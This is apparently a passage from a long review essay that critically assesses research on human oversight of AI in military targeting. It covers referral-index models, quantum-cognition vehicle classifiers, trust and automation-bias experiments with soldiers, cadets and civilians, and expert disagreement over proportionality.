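The operator does the same work in every row, but the default for unreviewed objects determines who is at risk when time runs out. Treating them as non-hostile lets more attackers through and endangers the ship's crew, while treating them as hostile endangers people in harmless aircraft. When an attacker is in doubt, the legal presumption of civilian status supports the non-hostile default.

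The machine's label looks like a good compromise here if the machine is as accurate on the leftover objects as on any others, which the last row assumes. It would be less accurate on them if it had referred them because its confidence in their labels was low. A designer can also set this default unintentionally, by leaving the machine's labels on the map when analysts run out of time.

### Which cases to refer

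To decide which objects the operator should see, Kaza and colleagues put a cost on each kind of error. In their experiment a false positive cost 8, a miss cost 12 and a correct label cost nothing. The referral index is the machine's expected cost for an object minus the operator's:

R(*p*, *w*) = machine's expected cost − operator's expected cost

The machine chooses whichever label has the lower expected loss. The expected loss is 12*p* for calling an object non-hostile and 8(1 − *p*) for calling it hostile. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4, where the machine's expected loss from deciding alone is highest. The operator's expected loss is 8(1 − *p*) × P_fp(*w*) + 12*p* × (1 − P_tp(*w*)). If R is positive, referring the object to the operator reduces the expected loss from errors.

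Take a doubtful object, with *p* = 0.4, when the operator has ten objects or fewer:

Machine: 12 × 0.4 = 4.8

Operator: 8 × 0.6 × 0.046 + 12 × 0.4 × 0.13 ≈ 0.8

R ≈ 4.0

Now take an object that is almost certainly harmless, with *p* = 0.05, when the operator has fifteen:

Machine: 12 × 0.05 = 0.6

Operator: 8 × 0.95 × 0.197 + 12 × 0.05 × 0.253 ≈ 1.65

R ≈ −1.05

Referring an object to the operator helps a great deal if the object is doubtful but does harm if it is clear, because the operator may never reach it and the software may then label it hostile at random.

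Kaza and colleagues prove that, for any fixed task load, the machine should refer the objects with the highest indices to the operator. The total expected loss is what the machine would incur by labelling everything itself, minus the sum of the referred objects' indices, so referring the highest indices minimises it. The machine repeats the calculation for each possible load and picks the one that reduces the expected loss most.

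Suppose a batch contains ten doubtful objects with *p* = 0.4 and many clear ones with *p* = 0.05. Referring only the ten doubtful objects reduces the loss by about 40 units. If a cautious commander tells the machine to refer five of the clear ones as well, the reduction falls to about 21, because the operator reaches only two-thirds of the doubtful objects on average and some clearly harmless ones are labelled hostile at random. Making non-hostile the default raises the reduction only to about 27, since the operator still spends time on easy cases. Requiring a person to look at everything can therefore leave civilians less safe if nobody provides more people or more time.

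The same arithmetic gives a more troubling result for objects that the machine rates as almost certainly hostile. At *p* = 0.95 and a load of ten or fewer, R is about −1.1, so the machine should label the object hostile without asking anyone. This is because the operator misses 13% of hostile objects and the model penalizes misses heavily. Under the simple model with these penalties, there is no benefit in showing the operator any object that the machine rates above about 83%. But if *p* is accurate, one in twenty objects rated at 95% is harmless. If a hostile label leads to an attack, no human would check these objects before they are attacked.

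### The two experiments

For their first experiment, Kaza and colleagues recruited 28 adults through public advertisements and paid them 25 Canadian dollars each. After three practice rounds, each participant did 24 two-minute rounds, six each with loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects, in random order and with rests as needed. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18 participants. They used the results to estimate the operator's two rates at each load.

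The simple model's rates came within ten percentage points of the measured ones. That margin is reasonably tight for a true positive rate of 87%, but wide for a false positive rate of 4.6%. An operator who flagged 14% of harmless objects would fall within it while making three times as many false positives as the model predicts. Discarding ten of the 28 participants may also have overstated how well people performed, since those who finished the fewest objects may have coped worst with the load.

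Heitz reports that psychologists' models that mix careful answers with guesses do not fully explain the speed-accuracy trade-off. In one harder task, accuracy still varied with response time after the researcher had excluded the likely guesses. So a real operator facing fifteen objects would probably rush some of them, instead of checking ten perfectly and abandoning five. The 12-second model is useful for seeing where errors could come from, but it probably overstates the accuracy of the first ten decisions.

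The second experiment tested the referral index on a new group of 15 people, 14 of whom produced valid data. The researchers generated 12 batches of 30 objects and used each batch in two of the 24 two-minute rounds. In one round the machine used the index to choose which objects to refer, and in the other it followed a "blind" policy of referring seven objects at random. The machine labelled the objects it did not refer, and the total cost included both its errors and the participant's.

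The index policy did better on average, with a paired t-statistic of 25.61 (*p*-value 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). A t-statistic that high means the advantage was very consistent across participants, but it doesn't give the size of the advantage. In the study's computer simulations, which used an idealised operator, the index policy cut costs by at least 15% compared with the blind policy in all 25 settings.

This is convincing evidence that choosing cases by their expected cost works better than choosing them at random, though random choice is a weak baseline. The participants' error rates were similar to those in the first experiment, so the improvement came from better selection of cases, not from better judgement on each case. A simpler policy might provide most of the benefit. In the simulations, a machine that always referred the same number of objects but chose them by the index did almost as well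 as the full policy.

The second experiment did not test overloaded operators. The blind policy gave people seven objects per round, and the index policy rarely gave them more than nine. Only the first experiment provides evidence of what happens at twelve or fifteen objects.

### From the radar screen to a real strike

The participants were civilian volunteers with a median age of about 25, and they had a decision tree with known error rates. Military staff have more training and may work faster, but no one can give them a decision tree that correctly identifies 87% of rocket launchers, so they have to decide which evidence matters as well as interpret it. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, a shortage of good data and a reliance on expert judgement limit what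 researchers can do about human error.

The model also treats each object as unrelated to the others, but an analyst who has called the first truck in a convoy hostile is likely to view the next one differently. It also assumes that whatever misleads the machine does not mislead the operator. But irrigation pipes that resemble launch tubes could fool both, and an object that the machine finds doubtful is probably harder than average for a person too. If the operator catches only 70% of hostile objects among the doubtful cases and flags 20% of harmless ones, the index at *p* = 0.4 falls from 4.0 to 2.4. Referral would still help, but much less than the experiment suggests.

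The model doesn't include trust, because the operator doesn't see the machine's assessment or consider why the machine referred the object. An analyst using Maven, by contrast, starts with a yellow box drawn around the truck, so automation bias could make the analyst's second opinion much less independent. The model also omits fatigue, since participants could rest between rounds. Kaza and colleagues suggest studying both in future work.

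The machine's probabilities may be the weakest point in practice. In the experiment, the researchers generated the objects, so they could calculate *p* from known frequencies. In a war, nobody knows what share of the trucks in a district carry rockets, and the enemy will try to make launchers look like ordinary trucks. If the software gives a family's van a 95% chance of being hostile because it has never processed a similar van, the index will keep the van from the operator, who might have noticed the mistake.

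Finally, the experiment treated a miss as worse than a false positive. That may suit a warship, where one missed missile could kill much of the crew. But it means the machine labels an object hostile once *p* exceeds 40%, when the object is still more likely to be harmless. That rule would be very hard to defend for attacking trucks in a village. If a false positive counted as nine times as bad as a miss, the machine would label an object hostile only above 90%. The referral index would also peak at 90%, so the operator would mainly see objects that the machine was close to labelling hostile.

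## Models that imitate human perception and judgement

Kaza and colleagues' task-load model describes an operator by two error rates and leaves out which objects the operator misidentifies and why. Other researchers try to model the perception and judgement behind such errors, and some want to build these models into the software. *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis* (Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues, 2025) proposes neural networks whose mistakes about ambiguous pictures make sense to a person. On this view, a network that mistakes a dark lorry with a long green load for a missile carrier is better than one that mistakes a white delivery truck for one.

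Models that make the same mistakes as people have some appeal, because operators who know what fools people could guess where the model would go wrong and double-check those cases. Mistakes a person wouldn't make are harder to anticipate, and after a few of them people may stop trusting software that is usually right.

### Quantum cognition and ambiguous images

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a wire cube. If you stare at it, the face that seemed to be at the front jumps to the back. A standard classical model assumes that the viewer sees one version or the other at every moment and jumps between them at random. Quantum cognition, which borrows the mathematics of quantum physics to describe thinking, instead treats the viewer's state before answering as a combination of both versions, called a superposition:

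state = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1

Here |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the two versions of the cube, and |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities that the viewer will report each one. Unlike ordinary probabilities, α and β can be negative or complex, so two routes to the same answer can partly cancel out, which physicists call interference.

Quantum cognition is a mathematical analogy. In *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation*, Maksymov (2026) distinguishes it from theories that the brain works by quantum effects, which he calls speculative. To model the flipping cube, he simulates an electron in a bowl-shaped well with a barrier in the middle. A ball without enough energy would bounce off the barrier, but an electron can sometimes pass through it, which is called tunnelling. In one run, the electron starts on the left and ends with a 65% chance of being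 on the right. Maksymov interprets this as a 65% chance that the viewer now sees the cube the other way. He describes his comparisons with human data as qualitative.

### Tunnelling inside a neural network

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through an activation function. The usual function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Maksimovic and Maksymov (2025), in *Transforming Traditional Neural Networks into Neuromorphic Quantum-Cognitive Models*, replace it with the probability *T* that an electron tunnels through a barrier. The sum plays the part of the electron's energy, *E*. For a barrier of height *V* and width *a*, when *E* is less than *V*:

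T = 1 / (1 + V² sinh²(κa) / (4E(V − E))), where κ = √(2m(V − E)) / ħ

In this formula *m* is the electron's mass and ħ is a constant of quantum physics. An electron with 5 electronvolts of energy has about a 1 in 2 billion chance of getting through a 10-electronvolt barrier one nanometre wide, and about a 1 in 24,000 chance if the barrier is half as wide. When the energy exceeds the barrier's height, a sine replaces the sinh, so the output can rise and fall as the sum grows, unlike ReLU's output, which never falls.

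The designer chooses the barrier's height and width, and otherwise trains the network much as usual. The network runs on an ordinary laptop, without quantum hardware. Maksimovic and Maksymov report that such a network can train 50 times faster than a conventional one. That speed would be useful, but it isn't evidence that the network perceives pictures as people do.

### The truck tests

Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues tried the method on trucks, because some European-made military trucks share a chassis and cabin design with civilian models. They took civilian trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and added 1,860 openly available images of military vehicles in the same format.

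Maksimovic and colleagues' tunnelling network reached a maximum accuracy of 99.06% and averaged about 92.13% after its 400th pass through the data. These are training figures, which measure how well a network labels pictures it has already learned from, not its accuracy on new trucks. The researchers report that it outperformed a conventional network, but also write that the two may have comparable overall accuracy.

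The comparison can't isolate the effect of tunnelling either, because the tunnelling network was also Bayesian, while the other was an ordinary network. A Bayesian network draws its weights at random from learned distributions and averages several answers. The civilian and military pictures also came largely from different sources, so both networks could have learned to recognise the source instead of the truck.

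The argument for human-like perception is based on which civilian trucks the networks misclassified as military. The conventional network's mistakes included two trucks with white cabins, which armies don't typically use. The tunnelling network's mistakes looked more excusable. Maksymov describes those trucks as having darker cabins and trailers carrying large, green, roughly missile-shaped loads.

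Both networks also labelled a fire engine and a truck with a red cabin as military. Maksimovic and colleagues note that people associate red with danger, but also that some of the military pictures in the training set showed tanks or artillery firing with a red flame. The flames could explain the mistake without any human-like psychology, and the conventional network made it too. Few people would take a fire engine for artillery because it is red. The mistake would be terrible in a town under bombardment, where fire engines drive towards the places that have just been hit.

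Maksymov accepts that the collection of pictures is too small for definitive conclusions, though he reports the same pattern in further tests. He also leaves out civilian vehicles that fighters have converted for combat, such as an ordinary truck with rocket tubes on its bed. These include many of the hardest cases, and he doubts that any near-term technology will recognise them reliably.

An earlier test on pictures of clothing gives mixed support. In Maksymov (2025), *Cognition in Superposition*, the tunnelling network scored 93.2% on trousers, against 90% for a conventional network, and both sometimes mistook trousers for dresses, as a person might. But the tunnelling network scored only 92.4% on ankle boots, which the conventional network labelled perfectly, and it sometimes mistook the boots for coats or trousers, which a sensible person seems unlikely to do.

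### Whether sensible errors protect civilians

Maksimovic and colleagues judged for themselves which of the network's mistakes looked reasonable. They did not ask other people to label the same trucks, so they could not show that the network's errors match human ones. They acknowledge that showing this would require human trials.

Even if a model matched human perception and judgement perfectly, that would not show that fewer civilians would die. In an invented example, two networks each wrongly flag 10 in every 1,000 civilian trucks as targets, and an operator checks every flagged truck. One network makes odd mistakes, such as flagging white delivery trucks, and the operator catches nine of the ten. The other makes human-like mistakes, and the operator catches only three because people tend to make the same ones. The odd network leaves one civilian truck in 1,000 marked for attack, and the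 human-like network leaves seven. The human-like network would have to wrongly flag only about 1.4 trucks in 1,000 to do as well.

Maksimovic and colleagues cite research in which people and models together were more accurate than either alone. But a model helps most when its mistakes differ from its operator's, which is a reason not to make it imitate the operator's errors. Predictable errors could still be useful if operators learned to slow down when they expected one, though hurried operators might not have time. If nobody checks the model's labels, only the number of wrong labels matters to civilians, even if each error looks reasonable.

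Maksimovic and colleagues suggest showing people the small pictures in random order, for about as long as a drone operator has to decide, and asking them to label each vehicle. That would be a good start, but supporting the claim about targeting would require real operators, footage like that from their own drones, and vehicles that neither network had trained on. Researchers could then check, picture by picture, whether the trucks that fool operators also fool the tunnelling network more often than they fool a conventional network of equal accuracy. They would also need to measure how often operators agree with one another, because a network cannot match all of them when they disagree.

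To learn about civilian harm, researchers would have to give each network's labels to operators. They could then count the civilian trucks that operators approved for attack and the military ones they missed.

### Agreeing or disagreeing with the machine

Humr, Canan and Demir (2025), in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making*, apply similar mathematics to how people respond to a machine's advice. They argue that classical probability is poor at modelling the effects of the order in which people receive information. In a 1997 Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans, for example, changing the order of two questions about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest changed the results by 15 points. The article has no new participants, and its main worked example is a simulation of a woman whose belief that she has Lyme disease rises and falls as she searches the web.

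In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) asked 192 people to act as imagery analysts. Forty-three were students at a graduate school for military officers, and the rest were online workers. Each person saw 21 pictures with labels from a simulated AI, which was right only 48% of the time, though the participants didn't know this. One group had to agree or disagree with the AI, while the other only had to acknowledge its advice. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to delegate the decision to the AI in future. They had a set time for this, between 5 and 35 seconds, and couldn't move on sooner.

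Humr and Canan counted a rating of at least 75 as a decision to delegate. People who had to agree or disagree delegated 1 to 5 percentage points more often at six of the seven time settings. At 20 seconds, they delegated half a percentage point less often.

At five seconds, 71.0% of the first group agreed with the AI, and 59.7% of those judgements led to delegation. The other 29.0% disagreed, and 13.9% of those judgements led to delegation:

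0.710 × 0.597 + 0.290 × 0.139 ≈ 0.464

In the group that only acknowledged the advice, the figure was 0.412. Humr and Canan call the gap a violation of the law of total probability, by which the chance of an outcome equals the sum of the chances of each route to it. Their quantum model allows for the gap by adding an interference term. With the five-second figures, the term can be as large as this:

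P(delegate) ≈ 0.464 + 0.261 × cos θ

Setting cos θ to about −0.2 gives 0.412. But because θ is adjustable, the model could have fitted any gap of up to 26 points in either direction. Fitting this gap is therefore very weak evidence for the model.

There's also a simple classical explanation. The law of total probability applies to people in the same conditions, but Humr and Canan compared two groups in different conditions. Someone who has just agreed with an AI may rate it more highly to be consistent, and a classical model can represent this by giving the two groups different chances of delegating. Humr and Canan accept this, but object that the data could not then test the model. Their objection is fair, but a quantum model with a free angle has much the same problem.

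They then fitted a mixed quantum and classical model, with five adjustable parameters, to the average ratings, and had difficulty matching the ratings at the shorter time settings. They did not report fitting a purely classical model to the same ratings, and they call their curves comparing the two kinds of model "illustrative only". So the experiment doesn't show that a quantum model explains the data better than a classical one. Humr and colleagues nevertheless appear to mean this experiment when they write that a study demonstrated quantum probability's advantage over classical models.

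The gaps may be partly due to chance. With 21 pictures spread over seven time settings, each group gave fewer than 300 ratings per setting, and differences of about four points would be common in samples that small even if the question had no effect. Humr and Canan report no significance test for the gaps.

If the effect is real, requiring analysts to click "agree" or "disagree" could make them slightly more willing to rely on a machine that is wrong half the time. However, the participants had nothing at stake and were only deciding whether an AI should catalogue pictures.

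Humr and colleagues also suggest that people should decide before they see the AI's answer. This seems sensible whichever mathematics is right, because an analyst can't copy the machine's label before seeing it.

### A simulated hour of weighing civilian harm

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models the judgement of whether an attack is proportionate, which is harder than recognising a truck. In its invented case, a human planner and an AI have an hour to make this judgement about a cyberattack on a coastal city's air-defence network. The attack would disable the network's servers for 60 minutes so that aircraft could get through, but it could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

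The simulation follows six quantities, each of which can raise or lower others as the hour goes on. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values:

| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Human expertise | 0.50 |
| AI competence | 0.40 |
| Shared awareness of the situation | 0.25 |
| The planner's trust in the AI | 0.40 |
| Authority delegated to the AI | 0.20 |
| The planner's mental workload | 0.30 |

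They also set the uncertainty of the environment at 0.35, which they consider high. The AI's authority changes according to this rule:

Rate of change = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With the starting values, the rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI begins to gain authority. For roughly the first half-hour, the planner and the AI learn from each other and the proportionality score stays just above zero. Then trust collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the hour, about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools treat this as a legal failure that should make the team delay, abandon or replan the attack. They conclude that a lawful balance is fragile when uncertainty is high.

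The collapse comes from the questionable assumption that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has. Under this assumption, the advantage falls below zero when the AI loses that authority. But disabling an air-defence network is worth the same to the attacker whether a person or a machine assessed the plan. The law also has no test based on how much of a planning hour produces a positive score.

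The choice of coefficients can also determine whether the AI gains or loses authority. When trust and shared awareness have both fallen to 0.10, the AI's authority changes under the published rule at a rate of 0.08 − 0.0875 = −0.0075, so it shrinks. If Maathuis and Cools had given uncertainty a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the rate would be +0.01 and the AI would gain authority. They give no measurements to support either weight.

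Maathuis and Cools write that delegating work to the AI relieves the planner, but their workload equation, as printed, has the opposite effect. It subtracts the share of work still done by hand, so the planner's workload grows faster when the AI does more. They don't print the formula for the proportionality score or most of the other coefficients, so readers can't work out how much the 44% depends on them.

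Maathuis and Cools wrote into their model's equations the behaviour that military doctrine led them to expect, such as withdrawing authority from the AI when uncertainty is high. They count it in the model's favour that the simulation reproduces this behaviour. Without field data, the simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, but that may still help researchers notice a consequence they hadn't thought of.

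To test the model, researchers could record trust, workload and delegation minute by minute in real planning exercises, ask military lawyers to judge the resulting plans independently, and see whether it predicts what happened. They could also use those exercises to study how it affects a planner when the software hands back its share of the work halfway through an assessment.

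## Experiments on people: trust in AI advice and judgements of proportionality

Maathuis and Cools had to guess how much their simulated planner would trust the AI. Other researchers have measured trust by giving people advice from a machine, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it. Their results conflict. In some experiments, people changed their answers to match those of a machine that was choosing at random. In others, soldiers trusted AI less than they trusted human analysts, or ignored its advice.

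### Soldiers and cadets

The largest recent study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. It used a close replica of a real AI targeting system to compare how people responded to strike recommendations from AI and from human analysts. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

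In the second experiment, participants also saw some of the source data behind each recommendation, and the preference for human analysts shrank. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) essay that appears to describe the same work reports that the extra detail eliminated this preference altogether and that the researchers found no automation bias, but it warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

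The comparison with human analysts doesn't measure how often soldiers catch a machine's mistakes. If soldiers approved 80% of the bad strikes that analysts recommended and 70% of those that AI recommended, they would show algorithm aversion but still approve most of the AI's mistakes. Closing this gap by approving more AI recommendations would protect civilians only if the extra approvals went to good recommendations.

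Men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's comment that cites the paper's tables. The comment appears below *AI for Military Support*, in which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted the paper's abstract.

Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored AI labels in a 2024 experiment. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 of them operated a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and was allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant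 difference to how often participants decided correctly.

In one set of clips, a man carried either a rifle or a camera, and participants did much worse when he carried the camera. If the published model is an ordinary logistic regression, its coefficients imply that, even in the clearer footage, they decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle and only 29% with the camera. That means they would have shot the man with the camera about seven times in ten. A correct label might have prevented this mistake, but on average the labels didn't help.

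Dobos and colleagues told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to disregard all of them. The study was also too small to rule out that a correct label changed the chance of a right decision by around ten percentage points. The statistical model estimated one average effect for rifles and cameras together, which could hide some benefit in the camera clips.

American cadets used AI advice, but cautiously. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians in nine countries. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst,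 and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are based on all rounds with advice, including those in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

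These rates understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because they include people who were already wrong and so couldn't be misled. If people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned a correct answer about one time in ten when the AI disputed it, and civilians about one time in three. But the civilians had scored only 52% in practice, which is close to chance. Many of them were guessing, so it was reasonable to follow advice from a source that might know better.

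Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage. Their analysis offers little support for this, since people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Timing is another possible explanation, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar. The study suggests that these cadets were harder to mislead than young civilians, but it can't show why.

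Its other main result is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that both were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, they would receive advice about 524 times, which is close to the reported total of 516. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as averse to algorithms.

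### Earlier experiments with civilians

The civilians came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which used the same aircraft task. Across the whole sample, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which an AI or an analyst advised them. This rate doesn't measure automation bias, because some of those changes corrected mistakes.

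People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that beginners learn enough to be impressed by AI before they learn enough to doubt it. Among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew more about AI were also better at choosing when to switch. About half of the changes were improvements at the lowest levels of background, compared with nearly 70% at the highest.

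In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight aerial-style images, one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Each image had a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, then participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could make mistakes but did not reveal that it was agreeing or disagreeing at random.

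When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy before hearing the robot was 72.1% in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second. In cases of disagreement, their final accuracy fell to 53.8% in the first and to 41.3%, worse than guessing, in the second.

Participants were selective about when they deferred to the robot. They were more likely to keep an answer if it was right, if they felt sure of it, or if they had identified the people in the image as civilians. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, changing an uncertain answer made sense. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's ability without evidence. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they had little chance to find out how good the robot was.

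### Why the results differ

A plausible explanation is that people defer when they have little evidence of their own. The four groups below differed in what they could check:

| Group | Evidence they could check | Response to AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues' students and online volunteers | Their memory of a symbol shown for 650 milliseconds | Reversed 58% to 67% of the answers that the AI disputed |
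| Kahn and colleagues' civilians | A picture of an aircraft and a written guide | Switched to the AI's answer in 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Kahn and colleagues' cadets | The same picture and guide | Switched in 8% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Dobos and colleagues' trainee officers | Video of the person they might shoot | No detectable effect |

The percentages measure slightly different things, and the groups also differed in age, training and skill, so this is only a pattern across studies. But it fits a result within Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, where people who kept their answers had started out more confident than people who changed them.

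If the explanation is right, the same analyst could be sceptical of one output and defer to another from the same system. The analyst can easily question a yellow box around a truck on clear video, but would find it much harder to question a score that rates a man as a likely militant, based on thousands of phone records, without seeing the evidence. Showing the evidence behind the score could help, but only if the analyst has time to read it.

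### What a time limit changes

A hurried analyst could ignore the software, accept its answer without watching the video, or make a quick judgement and then look at the software's answer. In an invented example where the analyst and the software make mistakes independently, ignoring the software gives 80% accuracy and accepting its answer gives 90%. If the analyst judges first and then looks at the software's answer, the two agree on the right answer in 72% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 2%, and disagree in 26%.

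If there's no time to settle disagreements with the software, skipping the video looks sensible, and busy people will probably do it. But if the unit moves to a new city where the software is right only 60% of the time, analysts who skip the video fall to 60% accuracy with no sign that anything has changed. Analysts who still make their own judgement see disagreements rise from 26% to 44% of cases, a strong warning that something is wrong.

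Most of these experiments can't show which shortcut people prefer. In the aircraft and missile tasks, participants had to answer before they saw the advice, so they couldn't skip their own check. By contrast, an analyst using Maven sees the software's box first. Dobos and colleagues showed labels and video together, but every clip ran for about 20 seconds.

Horowitz and Kahn gave people ten seconds to identify an aircraft in easier rounds and seven in harder ones, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so their results don't isolate the effect of time. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about 4 points after human advice. The harder rounds seem to have made people slightly more open to advice from either source. The time limit also applied only to their first answer, not to their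 decision about whether to change it after advice. Humr and Canan varied the time people had after seeing an AI's label, but they measured willingness to delegate future decisions.

The luggage-screening experiment is better evidence on this point, because hurried people cut short their own search without relying more on the automated aid. The same habit would be bad for targeting, because the team would lose some of the human check without gaining more from the software.

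Answering before seeing the advice does not reliably protect people from bad advice. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study answered first but still changed their answer more than half the time when the robot disagreed. Recording the first answer is still useful because a supervisor can see how often people and software disagree and whether that rate is rising.

To find out how time pressure affects reliance on AI, researchers would have to vary only the time limit, let people choose when to look at the advice, and record what they looked at before deciding. They would also need cases in which the software was wrong and the error was visible in the video.

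### Changes to the interface

Adding source data, as in *Black Box Warfare*, is the change with the best evidence from soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review favoured designs that make people verify the machine's answer themselves.

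Telling people how thoroughly the adviser, human or AI, had been tested affected cadets but not the matched civilians. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told that testing was extensive and in 4.6% when told it was unfinished. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, but the advice was equally unreliable in both conditions, so the cadets were responding to a false claim about quality. A contractor's exaggerated claim could mislead them in the same way, although an accurate one should help.

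Making the machine less human-like had very little effect. In Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of disputed answers when the adviser was an expressive humanoid and 65.1% when it was a plain device that displayed its answer in a text box. Warnings had no consistent effect across studies. People followed the robot's advice despite its warning that it could be wrong, whereas the Australian trainees appear to have ignored the labels after hearing a similar warning.

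None of these results shows how many seconds a better interface would add. The simple model of Kaza and colleagues' radar task gives a rough idea of the effect of a delay. If reading an explanation adds five seconds to each 12-second check, the operator can check only seven objects in a round instead of ten. The explanations would have to improve those seven decisions enough to make up for the three objects that nobody checks. A designer could reduce the delay by showing explanations only for doubtful cases, or for strikes that would endanger many civilians.

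### Low stakes and short sessions

Participants in these experiments knew that no one would die from their decisions, and the cadets earned 0.1% of their course marks for taking part. These conditions could bias the results in either direction. People may take less care when nothing is at stake, but they may also show more independence when researchers are watching and no superior is waiting for an answer.

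Short sessions are also poor tests of complacency. Holbrook and colleagues' participants made 12 decisions and Kahn and colleagues' made ten, whereas a targeting officer may work with a system for months and see it give correct answers hundreds of times. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which the advice is wrong half the time can't reproduce that problem, yet the greater danger in service may come from a system that is usually right but occasionally makes a terrible mistake.

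The aircraft experiments also did not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a threat or a civilian because the software raised no alert. These errors matter for collateral damage because much of the harm is to families whom nobody detected. A fair test would have to include houses that the software marked as empty but where the video showed signs that someone lived there.

Finally, most participants decided alone. In a real operations centre, orders can lead people to rely on the machine whatever they privately think of it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the result can be as harmful as automation bias, even if no individual shows that bias.

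### How many civilian deaths are too many

The researchers defined a correct answer for the tasks above, but the proportionality rule does not provide one. In *Unreliable Protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts at least agree with one another.

The survey covered 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 U.S. citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers worked. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much collateral damage would be legitimate. Everyone was given the same facts, so their answers differed mainly because they weighed civilian lives against military advantage differently.

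Statman and colleagues judged the answers by three standards. Convergence means that experts give similar answers. Sensitivity means that answers change when something relevant changes, such as the military value of the target. Robustness means that irrelevant things don't affect the answers. The Israel Democracy Institute report on the study gives examples such as the order of the scenarios, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and an unrelated number shown shortly before the question.

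Unlike the general public, the academics and the officers did well on sensitivity, but neither group of experts reached reasonable convergence. They mostly agreed that a more valuable target could justify more civilian deaths, but not on how many. Statman and colleagues conclude that this disagreement casts doubt on how reliably the rule protects civilians, even when both sides try to obey it. De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan returned to the problem in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), where the word "disturbing" in the subtitle refers to the earlier study.

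Legal or military training may explain why experts were more sensitive to the facts than the public. But the researchers compared existing groups and did not train anyone, so people with better judgement may simply have been more likely to become experts. The experts still disagreed with one another, so teaching commanders the rule more thoroughly would probably not be enough to make them apply it the same way.

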